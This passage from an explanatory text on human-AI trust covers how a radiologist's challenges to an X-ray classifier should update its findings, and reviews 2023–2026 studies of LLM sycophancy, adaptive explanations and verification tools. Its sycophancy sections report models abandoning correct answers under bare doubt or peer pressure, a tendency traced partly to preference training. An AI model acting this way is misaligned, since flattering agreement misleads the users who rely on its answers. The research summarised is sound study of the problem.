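General distrust can make individual challenges less informative. A radiologist who distrusts the classifier on all portable images may start to challenge its correct findings too. If she challenged 90% of the wrong ones and 60% of the correct ones, *k* would fall to 1.5 and a challenged finding would be correct with probability 0.61. If she challenged every portable finding, the probability would stay at 0.70, and her challenges would no longer help identify errors.

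### When to hold, recheck or change

A program can hold the finding, change it, or have someone recheck it. The best choice depends on the losses as well as the probability. Suppose that keeping a wrong finding and replacing a right one each have a loss of 10, and that a recheck always finds the truth but has a loss of its own. For a challenged finding from a fixed scanner, holding has an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and changing has an expected loss of 7.5. For one from a portable scanner, the figures are 5.6 and 4.4. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss:

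| Loss from a recheck | Challenged finding, fixed scanner | Challenged finding, portable scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recheck | Recheck |
| 3 | Hold | Recheck |
| 5 | Hold | Change |

Let *p* be the probability that the challenged finding is right, *M* the loss from keeping a wrong finding, *B* the loss from replacing a right one and *r* the loss from a recheck. Then:

- Hold if *p* is above 1 − *r*/*M*.
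- Change if *p* is below *r*/*B*.
- Recheck if *p* is in between.

If nobody can recheck the finding in time, the program should change it when *p* is below *M* / (*M* + *B*). This threshold is 0.5 when the losses are equal, but they often aren't. Suppose the classifier reports a healthy lung, and missing a collapsed lung has a loss of 40 while a false alarm has a loss of 10. The threshold is then 0.8, so the program should report a possible collapsed lung even on a fixed scanner, where the original finding is right with probability 0.75.

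These rules assume only two possible findings. If there are five, a challenge can make the original probably wrong without showing which other finding is right. The challenged portable finding has a probability of 0.44, and if the other four findings share the remaining 0.56 equally, each has only 0.14, so the original is still the best single guess. A challenge that names no alternative is then a reason to recheck or report lower confidence, but rarely to give a different answer. If she names an alternative, she also gives evidence about which answer should replace the original.

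### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation doesn't include her reason for the challenge. If she says the apparent edge of the lung is only a fold of skin, a second reader can look at that spot, and what they find may outweigh any evidence from her past record. A program could estimate *k* separately for challenges with and without a reason, but it would need many more cases.

The two challenge rates are also hard to measure. Suppose the hospital has confirmed only ten wrong portable findings and she challenged six of them. A 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Even if the 20% rate for right findings were exact, the probability that a challenged portable finding is right would be 0.60 at the low end of that interval and 0.36 at the high end, so the hospital would not know whether to believe her or the classifier. The hospital also has to check some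 findings she lets pass, because otherwise it never learns how many errors she missed.

The classifier's probability for this image is a better starting point than its average accuracy, provided its probabilities are calibrated. But if she challenged the finding because she saw a low score on the screen, the program would count that score twice. It could also overcount repeated challenges. Applying *k* = 3 each time she says "that's wrong" would lower the probability for a fixed scanner from 0.75 to 0.50 and then to 0.25, even if she had not looked at the image again.

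### How language models respond to doubt

The classifier changes a finding only if someone programs it to, but a language model takes the challenge as further input and produces a new answer, which may differ from the first for no good reason. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

An early experiment, FlipFlop (Laban et al., 2023), tested ten models with five kinds of challenge. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that, in this experiment, simply asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Later experiments distinguish two kinds of revision after a challenge: harmful revisions, which change a right answer to a wrong one, and beneficial revisions, which change a wrong answer to a right one.

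Tran tested which part of a user's message causes the change. The main experiment asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 200 trivia questions. It answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then continued each conversation with different second messages:

| Second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, without disagreeing | 0 | 5 | 57% |
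| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

(Most of the right answers "lost" after the user stated the right one were scoring errors.)

The model moved toward a stated alternative whether or not it was true. Bare doubt mostly led it to replace right answers with wrong ones. It lost 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. At those rates, bare doubt would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 20% of the challenged answers were initially right. If a model with those rates handled the radiologist's challenges on portable images, the accuracy of the challenged findings would fall from 44% to 26%.

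The difference between a stated answer and a repeated question held across the other models and datasets Tran retained. Most of the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Tran did not test commercial models or real conversations, and describes most of the results as exploratory.

Tran also looked at errors that remained after the question was repeated. Starting a new chat corrected none of the Qwen model's 81 such errors. Giving the model the option to abstain was not much better, because it abstained on 94% of the errors but also on 62% of its right answers. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

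A recheck can also make correct answers wrong if it finds the wrong material. Tran tested four models by inserting a sentence from documents about the question. The best-ranked sentence containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while the best-ranked sentence without it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%. A program therefore needs to check whether new evidence bears on the disputed answer before adding it to the conversation.

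Detailed complaints seem to help more than bare ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 81.7% of responses when it got no feedback, 84.9% when a simulated user said only that the response was wrong, and 90.9% when the user identified the problem without giving the solution.

### Easier to mislead than to correct

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares harmful and beneficial answer changes under social pressure. Four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw answers from six simulated peers and then answered again. The models lost 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one.

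Qu and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, measured against a condition in which the peers gave mixed answers. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points over that baseline, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 18.8. But three of the six mixed peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the baseline already favoured the right answer and left less room for beneficial revision to increase. They also acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

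Differences between the models matter more for choosing one. When their peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Qwen almost always followed its peers, Gemma rarely did, and neither was good at telling when the peers were right.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful revision only when every peer was wrong, and asking a model to reflect before finalising its answer made it less likely to change that answer at all. The peers gave no reasons for their answers, so the experiment shows how models respond to agreement alone, not to arguments.

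### What a flip rate hides

Many studies report a single flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a challenge. The rate can be high because the model corrects errors, gives up right answers, or answers inconsistently even when nobody objects.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, removed one ambiguity by challenging only right answers. They told each of seven models to write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked a model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument and asked again. The average share of right answers that a model abandoned ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

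Arguments from other models were about as persuasive as a model's own. Models abandoned an average of 50.2% of their right answers after ten-sentence arguments they had written themselves and 48.6% after ones by other models. The gap was larger for some models, such as GPT-5.1, which abandoned 21.3% after its own arguments and 15.5% after other models'. These arguments were all anonymous. When the researchers told a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, the flip rate rose for every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, even though this information added no evidence about the answer.

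The flip rate also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% across the seven models in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in questions about moral disputes. The experiment did not measure whether models would accept a good argument against a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every challenge would have received a perfect score.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without a challenge, then subtracted the rate at which the model changed its answer without the challenge from the rate with it.

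On 240 short moral scenarios, which models changed their answers most depended on the type of challenge. Compared with no challenge, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often when a fairly confident user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt without offering an alternative. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 points for mild doubt. Across ten of the models, the rankings for opposing opinions and for challenges without an alternative had an average correlation of −0.01, so a model that keeps its answer when a user states an opposing opinion may still change it when asked "Are you sure?".

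An opposing opinion also had much more effect when a model was already undecided. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every scenario 21 times, and the effect was about 40 points larger where those judgments were split than where they all agreed. Bayes' rule would partly predict this, since the same evidence moves a probability near 0.5 further than one near 1. But an opposing opinion did not shift Claude Opus 5's judgments even when they were split, and some other models changed answers on which all 21 judgments had agreed.

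The moral scenarios had no right answers, so the researchers also tested six of the models on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, with a gap of 51 points after an opposing opinion. It often wrote out the calculation again after a challenge, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and most of its changes came in replies with no visible calculation. A single flip rate would count both kinds of change as faults.

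### The link to human preferences

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People choose between two responses, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the second model will score agreement higher even when the person is wrong.

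Tran reports that Sharma and colleagues (2024) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced it partly to preference judgments that rewarded agreement. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy increased with model size and with training on preference judgments. According to Nikeghbal and colleagues, Shapira and co-authors (2026) worked out formally how this training can amplify sycophancy.

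Such a reward trains a model to act as if *k* in the earlier calculation were large for every user. Changing the answer can please the person who objected, whether or not the objection was informative. The change would often leave that person worse off, but someone comparing two responses may not know which is right.

Preference training is unlikely to be the only cause. Tran also cites work by Wei and colleagues showing that sycophancy increased with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Even a model with no preference for agreement could change its answer if it treated "I think that's wrong" as strong evidence of an error.

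### Suppressing agreement and its cost

The simplest remedy is an instruction not to defer to the user. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tried this with 12,165 yes/no questions based on Chinese web searches. Users stated a belief with the question, not after an answer, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain. When the belief was wrong, the instruction raised the accuracy of Qwen-Plus by up to 7.2 percentage points, but did not raise the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 or Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Without step-by-step reasoning, the latter two models often moved from a right answer to "uncertain", which reduces false agreement but also withholds a correct answer.

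Instructions can also make a model ignore good corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) included questions that models had first answered wrongly, with a user or source then asserting the right answer. Sycophancy and useful updating correlated at 0.90 across open-weight models, with and without simple remedies such as anti-sycophancy instructions and steering, which adjusts a model's internal numerical values while it runs. A remedy that appeared to reduce sycophancy could simply have made the model less likely to change any answer.

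Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, faces the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models on four sets of questions. They measured how often a model gave up a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?". They also measured how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence, and how often it did so when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The averages before fine-tuning were:

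| Model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected by a reference note | Wrong answers corrected by the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse responses. Training only for resistance to pressure lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers by 32.9 percentage points on one fact-checking dataset, but it also lowered the rate of justified corrections by 48.9 to 53.7 points. But on a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased justified corrections by about 10. Training for both resistance and justified correction failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of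 model and dataset.

Ma and colleagues found a possible reason inside the models. The components that contributed most to the two kinds of revision overlapped substantially, so suppressing one kind was likely to affect the other. They tried to separate the two by steering, with modest gains that varied between models.

These tests assume that a challenge without evidence gives the model no reason to change its answer, which is not true of every user. Ma and colleagues count a change as unsupported if the user gave no evidence, and their scripted user challenged answers whether or not they were right. That user's challenges carry no information, so the model should keep its answer. But a radiologist who challenges wrong findings three times as often as right ones provides evidence even when she gives no reason, and a model trained to ignore every unexplained challenge would be wrong to ignore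 hers. The experiments also do not measure how often real users challenge right and wrong answers, so they cannot show how much weight a deployed system should give to a typical challenge.

### Recording confidence before the challenge

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, proposes a remedy that requires no training. Before reading the user's reply, the system writes a private list of the claims its work depends on. For each claim, it records a probability and the evidence, such as a test the code passed. It then follows a rule based on the recorded probability and how specific the complaint is:

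| Recorded probability | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault and change the work only if the check confirms it |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question first if the complaint could concern several claims | Fix that claim and leave the rest |

Bui, who works at Google, tested the method on five Gemini models. In one experiment, a simulated user complained about reports and calculations the models had already produced. Across the five models, the complaint was mistaken in 75 trials and valid in 25.

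| Method | Right work broken after a mistaken complaint | Faulty work fixed after a valid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 12.0% | 92% |

The record and the rule were the same in the last two rows, so most of the improvement comes from the timing. Bui suggests that after reading the complaint, a model writes a weaker record that agrees with the complaint.

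Bui's measure of expected loss quantifies this trade-off. It multiplies the rate of each kind of error by its severity and averages the two. Recording first reduced harmful revisions by 42.7 percentage points and beneficial ones by 4. If mistaken and valid complaints were equally common, failing to correct a wrong answer would have to be nearly 11 times as bad as changing a right answer to a wrong one for the original method to be better. However, the 4-point drop is one trial out of 25, so the true ratio could be very different.

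In a separate test on exam questions, half of the user's hints challenged a right answer and half identified a real mistake. As instructions to stand firm became more insistent, the models rejected more hints of both kinds. Bui scored each method by averaging the share of mistaken hints rejected and the share of valid hints accepted. Recording claims first scored at least as well as the best of those instructions on every model.

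Tran's results also suggest that a program should measure confidence before a user objects. One measure was the average probability that the Qwen model assigned to the words of its answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones before any challenge, but 0.63 after a user insisted on a wrong answer. Another measure, the probability the model gave when asked whether its own answer was true, scored about 0.86 both times. The comparison covers one model and one set of questions.

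One reason for caution about Bui's results is that the simulated users' mistaken complaints were usually brief and vague. This gave a rule that discounts vague complaints an advantage it might lose with real people, whose vague complaints may be right. Early records can also entrench mistakes. Smaller models that started with a wrong financial calculation sometimes kept it after a helpful hint. In coding tasks, writing a full record at every turn sometimes preserved unfinished work, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did better when it wrote one only if its confidence was below 0.9. With that threshold, it fixed 74% of the real bugs users reported, compared with 52% without any record.

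The fixed rule also takes no account of who is complaining. Given a 0.70 probability for a portable finding and a bare "I don't think that's right", it would keep the finding and ask the radiologist for details. Her challenge record lowers that probability to 0.44, which may justify a recheck even if she can't explain her doubt. A hospital could combine the two approaches by storing the classifier's probability before she sees the finding, then updating it with her own challenge rates:

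```json
{
  "finding": "collapsed lung",
  "situation": "image from a portable scanner",
  "probability_right": 0.70,
  "checks": [],
  "recorded_at": "2026-10-05T14:19:00Z",
  "challenge": {
    "asserted_by": "radiologist 4",
    "received_at": "2026-10-05T14:20:00Z",
    "reason": null,
    "alternative": null,
    "rate_when_wrong": 0.60,
    "rate_when_right": 0.20
  },
  "probability_after": 0.44,
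  "action": "recheck"
}
```

The `reason` and `alternative` fields are empty, so this was a bare challenge. If she later explains her doubt, the program can direct the second reader to the disputed part of the image. The result of the recheck determines what to do with this finding, but a lasting change to the classifier would need more than one case. The recheck also shows whether her challenge was justified. The hospital can use that result, along with results for a sample of findings she did not challenge, to update her challenge rates.

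## Adjusting explanations and evidence to the user's trust

A program that keeps its answer after a challenge can still change what it shows with that answer. The radiologist might see the classifier's error rate, an argument for its finding, or a reason to doubt the finding. What she distrusts determines which of these helps her. The best time to show it may also depend on how much she trusts the classifier, an idea researchers have tested in several experiments.

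### What a system can offer

In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) use "assurance" to mean any property or behavior of an automated system that raises or lowers a user's trust. Their survey sorts the assurances that designers create into seven classes by how much the system's main function depends on them. A robot's learned ability to avoid danger is an integral assurance because it changes how the robot drives. A speedometer for the operator is supplemental, since the robot would drive the same way without it.

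The table lists the classes from most integral to most supplemental. The survey does not link the classes to objects of distrust, so the last two columns are an interpretation.

| Class | What the system offers | Object of distrust it could address | Scanner case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Goals that match the user's; cautious learning; a warning when conditions differ from those in training | Goal of the system; data | A warning that an image is unlike the training images |
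| Interpretable models | A model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree | Model | The rules the classifier follows |
| Human-like behavior | Gestures, speech or manners that people recognise | Interface | Hesitant wording for an uncertain finding |
| User interaction | A way for the user to supply information or share the work | One answer | A request to mark the part of the image she doubts |
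| Self-assessment | An estimate of the system's own uncertainty, or a simplified account of a complex model | One answer; model | A probability for this finding |
| Information visualization | Results that the system has processed for display | Model; data | A chart of accuracy by scanner type |
| User assessment | Raw records that the user interprets alone | Model | A list of past findings beside the confirmed diagnoses |

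Developers have to build integral assurances in from the start, but they can add supplemental ones much later. A hospital whose radiologist already distrusts the classifier will therefore choose mostly from the supplemental ones. Israelsen and Ahmed warn that supplemental assurances are weaker because they encourage appropriate use but depend on people interpreting them correctly.

None of the seven classes provides much evidence about the organisation behind a system. The survey covers only whether users find the system competent and predictable, and whether they find the situation normal. It excludes the formal evidence that developers prepare for certification and leaves distrust to future work.

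People may also react to features that nobody meant as assurances, such as a robot's old tires. Intended assurances can also fail to change behavior. In one experiment the survey cites, feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's stated trust without a matching change in their behavior. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to influence how people use a system, which is easier to measure than trust. In 2018 they knew of no system that observed how a user responded to an assurance and then adapted.

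### Warning people who rely on a system too much

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes an early system of this kind. In an online experiment, 116 people guided a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road automatically or inspect an image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The images were clear enough for people to be right more than 75% of the time on average.

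The program inferred people's trust in the drone from their choices, without asking them about it. If a person chose automatic inspection, the program assumed they expected the drone to do better than they would. It counted this choice as over-trust if the drone was in fact less reliable than the person. Choosing manual inspection when the drone was more reliable would count as under-trust, but the experiment tested only over-trust.

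The program warned people who over-trusted the drone at a checkpoint if they had also done so at one or both of the previous two. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A gauge on the screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout. People who saw only the gauge kept using automatic inspection in bad weather. Warnings significantly changed people's choices, and one of the warned groups was significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than the group without warnings.

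The method compares trust with actual performance, so it can avoid flagging justified distrust. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of images of either type without the classifier. The program would not warn her for preferring her own reading on portable images, where the classifier is right 70% of the time, but it would treat the same preference on fixed images as under-trust. The program needs both success rates to do this. In the experiment, the researchers set the drone's rate themselves, but a hospital would have to measure both the radiologist's accuracy and the classifier's.

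*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a later method that also accounts for whether a cue is likely to work. Pred-RC compares how likely a person is to rely on the system with and without information about the system's confidence, and uses the comparison to decide whether to show that information.

### Explanations for low and high trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed an AI assistant's explanations according to how much people said they trusted it. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each, they chose an answer alone, saw the assistant's answer with a confidence percentage, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the assistant to help with the task, based on all the problems so far.

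In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-choice school science questions. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for patients described by a list of symptoms. Without help, the science participants were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. Each condition had 30 participants in the science task and 20 in the diagnosis task.

The experiments used real participants but synthetic patients, and all but one used a simulated assistant. A program randomly generated the simulated assistant's answers so that it was right 71% of the time and its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Some of the science experiments used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

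Before testing any explanations, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether trust affected what people did when the assistant disagreed with them. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant therefore added a supporting explanation if a participant's last rating was below 5 and a counter-explanation if it was above 8. The supporting explanation argued for the assistant's answer in three or four sentences. The counter-explanation kept the answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds in advance. For example, one case described a seven-year-old boy with a fever, throat pain and a hoarse voice. The supporting explanation for acute laryngitis cited his hoarseness and a recent cold, while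 the counter-explanation cited the pain in his right tonsil, which might suggest tonsillitis.

The table compares each intervention with an assistant that never explained its answers, at moments when trust was low or high and the participant had initially disagreed with the assistant. The ranges cover the two science settings and the diagnosis task.

| Intervention | Error it targets | Under-reliance plus over-reliance | Accuracy of final decisions |
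|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation, trust below 5 | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, trust above 8 | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

Explaining every answer worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate overall. On the science questions with the well-calibrated assistant, they made people with low trust reject more right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped trusting the explanations. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and with the overconfident assistant they left people with high trust worse off than no explanations did.

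An assistant that used one intervention when the user's trust was low and the other when it was high gave the best overall results on both tasks. The researchers tested this combination only with the well-calibrated assistant.

They also tested delays without explanations. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the answer reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Showing people with low trust the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds did not help. The message was untrue, because the assistant was not doing any extra reasoning.

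The one experiment with a real AI used the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on the science questions, with two groups of 30 people. The model reasoned through each question ten times and gave its most common answer. The supporting explanation was one of the lines of reasoning that led to that answer, and the counter-explanation was one that led to the other answer, if any did. When trust was low or high, people's final accuracy was 67.8% with these explanations and 58.4% without them. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with them and 65.1% without, and over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without.

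The results support adjusting explanations to trust, but they have several weaknesses. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may account for part of the improvement. The comparisons also count moments rather than people, so anyone who distrusted the assistant throughout contributed many more low-trust moments than others. When the researchers averaged by person, the trends were similar, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough such moments to include. An explanation can also change a person's trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may not be comparable.

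The fixed thresholds are also cruder than Okamura and Yamada's comparison with actual performance, because a rating of 9 triggers a counter-explanation even if the assistant is far more accurate than the user. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest taking the assistant's accuracy into account in future.

### Helping users check an answer

A system can give the user the means to check an answer instead of arguing for or against it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to do this. An AI had extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about endangered animals. The researchers replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible false ones and asked 162 people to judge whether each fact was correct. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant,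 and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the facts, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people made very different kinds of mistakes depending on what they were shown. If exactly 30% of the facts were false, the figures imply that people caught about 74% of the false ones with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanations. People shown the explanations made up for this by accepting nearly all the true facts. That would be a bad trade in a hospital, where a missed error may do much more harm than an unnecessary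 check.

People trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the article or the paragraphs. But their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts rose, even though the AI was the same in every group.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations in general. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a false answer anyway. An AI instructed to check the answer, or to argue both sides, might have misled fewer people. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and professionals might check more carefully.

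Short excerpts may leave out too much when an answer draws on a whole document. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate with the full article than with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, put checking in a separate part of the program. In workshops with 42 designers of apps and websites, they found that experienced designers doubted AI answers that came without sources. Some junior designers did not realise they needed to check, and others found checking a nuisance. The researchers built a prototype with a verification mode that offers three checks:

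- **Source** looks for matching content in the company's own research.
- **Double check** searches the web, and highlights a statement in blue if it finds similar content and in red if it does not.
- **Compare** shows the answers of several AI systems to the same question.

A decision mode then ranks the answers by how well they did in these checks. Twenty practitioners used existing chatbots and then the prototype to choose a problem with Netflix's interface. They rated each on five aspects of trust, with 1 point for good, 0 for okay and −1 for needing improvement. The average total rose from −0.1 for the existing chatbots to 3.65 for the prototype.

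This result does not show that the verification mode improved anyone's judgment, because Yoon and colleagues did not measure whether participants accepted good answers and rejected bad ones. Everyone also used the prototype second, after practising the task with the chatbots. Some participants said that the presence of verification tools alone made the prototype seem more responsible, which would raise their trust even if the checks were useless. The checks may also miss errors, because AI systems that learned from similar material may repeat the same mistake, just as two X-ray classifiers trained on the same images may both fail on images from portable machines.

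### When an explanation does harm

A language model asked to defend an answer will often produce a fluent argument whether or not the answer is right. Srinivasan and Thomason instructed GPT-4o to make a convincing case for each diagnosis regardless of whether it believed the diagnosis was correct. Their participants seem to have resisted the bad arguments to some extent, because the sum of under-reliance and over-reliance fell. If the arguments had been equally persuasive for right and wrong answers, under-reliance would have fallen by as much as over-reliance rose, and the sum would not have changed. The participants in the fact-checking experiment were much less successful at spotting false answers that came with explanations.

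If an explanation is equally persuasive for right and wrong answers, its effect depends on how often the disputed answers are right. At the challenge rates from the previous section, 75% of the findings the radiologist challenges on fixed scanners are right, compared with 44% on portable ones. Suppose there are only two possible findings, and an explanation persuades her to withdraw 20% of her justified challenges and 20% of her unjustified ones.

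| Per 1,000 challenged findings | Right findings she now accepts | Wrong findings she now accepts | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| Portable scanner | 88 | 112 | −24 |

The same explanation would help her on fixed images but harm her on portable ones, where she most needs help. A program should therefore not present arguments for a finding just because she doubts it.

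An explanation can also fail because it doesn't address what the user distrusts. Suppose a second radiologist thinks the people who labelled the training images made mistakes. The program shows him a heat map, which colors the parts of an X-ray that most affected the classifier's output, and it highlights the lung. That might reassure someone who thought the classifier was relying on text in the corner of the image. But a classifier trained on wrong labels could also respond to the lung and still misclassify the X-ray, so the heat map doesn't address his doubt. He needs to know who labelled the images, how they did it, and what an expert found on rereading a sample. Similarly, the fact-checking tools can show whether an answer matches the article, but they don't help someone who distrusts the article itself.

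A wrong estimate of trust can also lead the system to give the wrong kind of explanation. Someone who already trusts the system too much may receive an argument for its answer, and someone who trusts it too little may receive reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust using information from session records, such as the assistant's recent accuracy, rather than users' ratings. None had an F1 score above 0.50 out of 1 for detecting low or high trust.

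In the scanner case, even an honest rating could lead the program to choose the wrong explanation. If most of the radiologist's images come from fixed scanners, she might rate the classifier 9 out of 10 overall. When she then opens a portable image, a program using this rating would show her a counter-explanation, although she already doubts the finding. An override could cause the opposite mistake. If she rejects a finding on a fixed image because she knows the patient's history, the program might infer distrust and show her arguments for the next finding, which she was already inclined to accept.

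Some of these risks come from selecting information to influence a person's behavior. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust. Users who know this can also correct the estimate.

### What to show the radiologist

The radiologist's trust record shows that she finds the classifier unreliable on portable images. A heat map would show which part of one image affected the finding, but not how often findings on such images are right. The hospital should instead show her the classifier's accuracy for each type of scanner, along with the number of images behind each figure:

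> Portable scanners: right on 210 of 300 images (70%). Fixed scanners: right on 540 of 600 images (90%).

With 300 images, a 95% confidence interval for the portable figure is about 65% to 75%. The hospital should choose the images regardless of whether she challenged the findings, since challenged findings are more likely to be wrong.

A wrong trust estimate matters less for these figures than for explanations, because the figures are useful at any level of trust. They confirm her doubts about portable images, and they would give a colleague who trusted the classifier on every image reason for caution. The program selects what to show based on the complaint and the object of distrust, and the trust estimate affects at most how prominently the program shows it.

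A program could store the response with her record:

```json
{
  "responds_to": {
    "trustor": "radiologist 4",
    "trustee": "X-ray classifier, version 2",
    "situation": "image from a portable scanner",
    "complaint": "unreliability"
  },
  "answer_changed": false,
  "evidence": {
    "kind": "accuracy by scanner type",
    "portable": { "right": 210, "checked": 300 },
    "fixed": { "right": 540, "checked": 600 }
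  },
  "shown_at": "2026-10-05T14:21:00Z"
}
```

The `trustee` field ties the figures to version 2. If the supplier releases version 3, the program should stop showing them until the hospital has tested the new version.

She also needs to know her own accuracy on portable images, because if she is right less than 70% of the time without the classifier, she should still usually follow it on those images.

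None of these experiments tested accuracy figures for separate kinds of case, and users may not act on such figures. In the drone experiment, a reliability gauge was always visible, yet people who relied too much on the drone did not change their behavior until a warning appeared. So the hospital should probably show the accuracy figure for portable images next to the finding whenever she opens one, not on a statistics page she has to look up.

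## Correcting the model from users' objections

Accuracy figures can help the radiologist decide when to follow the classifier, but the classifier will still be wrong on 30% of portable images. To lower that rate, someone has to change the model, usually by retraining it. To guide that change, her objection has to become a corrected label ("this lung is healthy"), a corrected reason ("the text in the corner doesn't matter") or a request for new data ("it needs more portable images").

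### What users offer as corrections

In 2007, most systems that learned from users accepted only a corrected label. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues tested what feedback people would give if they could say anything. Two learning algorithms had sorted emails from the company Enron into four folders, such as "Personal" and "Resume". Thirteen students with no background in computer science read printouts of the emails. Each printout explained the choice of folder with a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email. The students thought aloud and wrote feedback on the printouts to improve the predictions.

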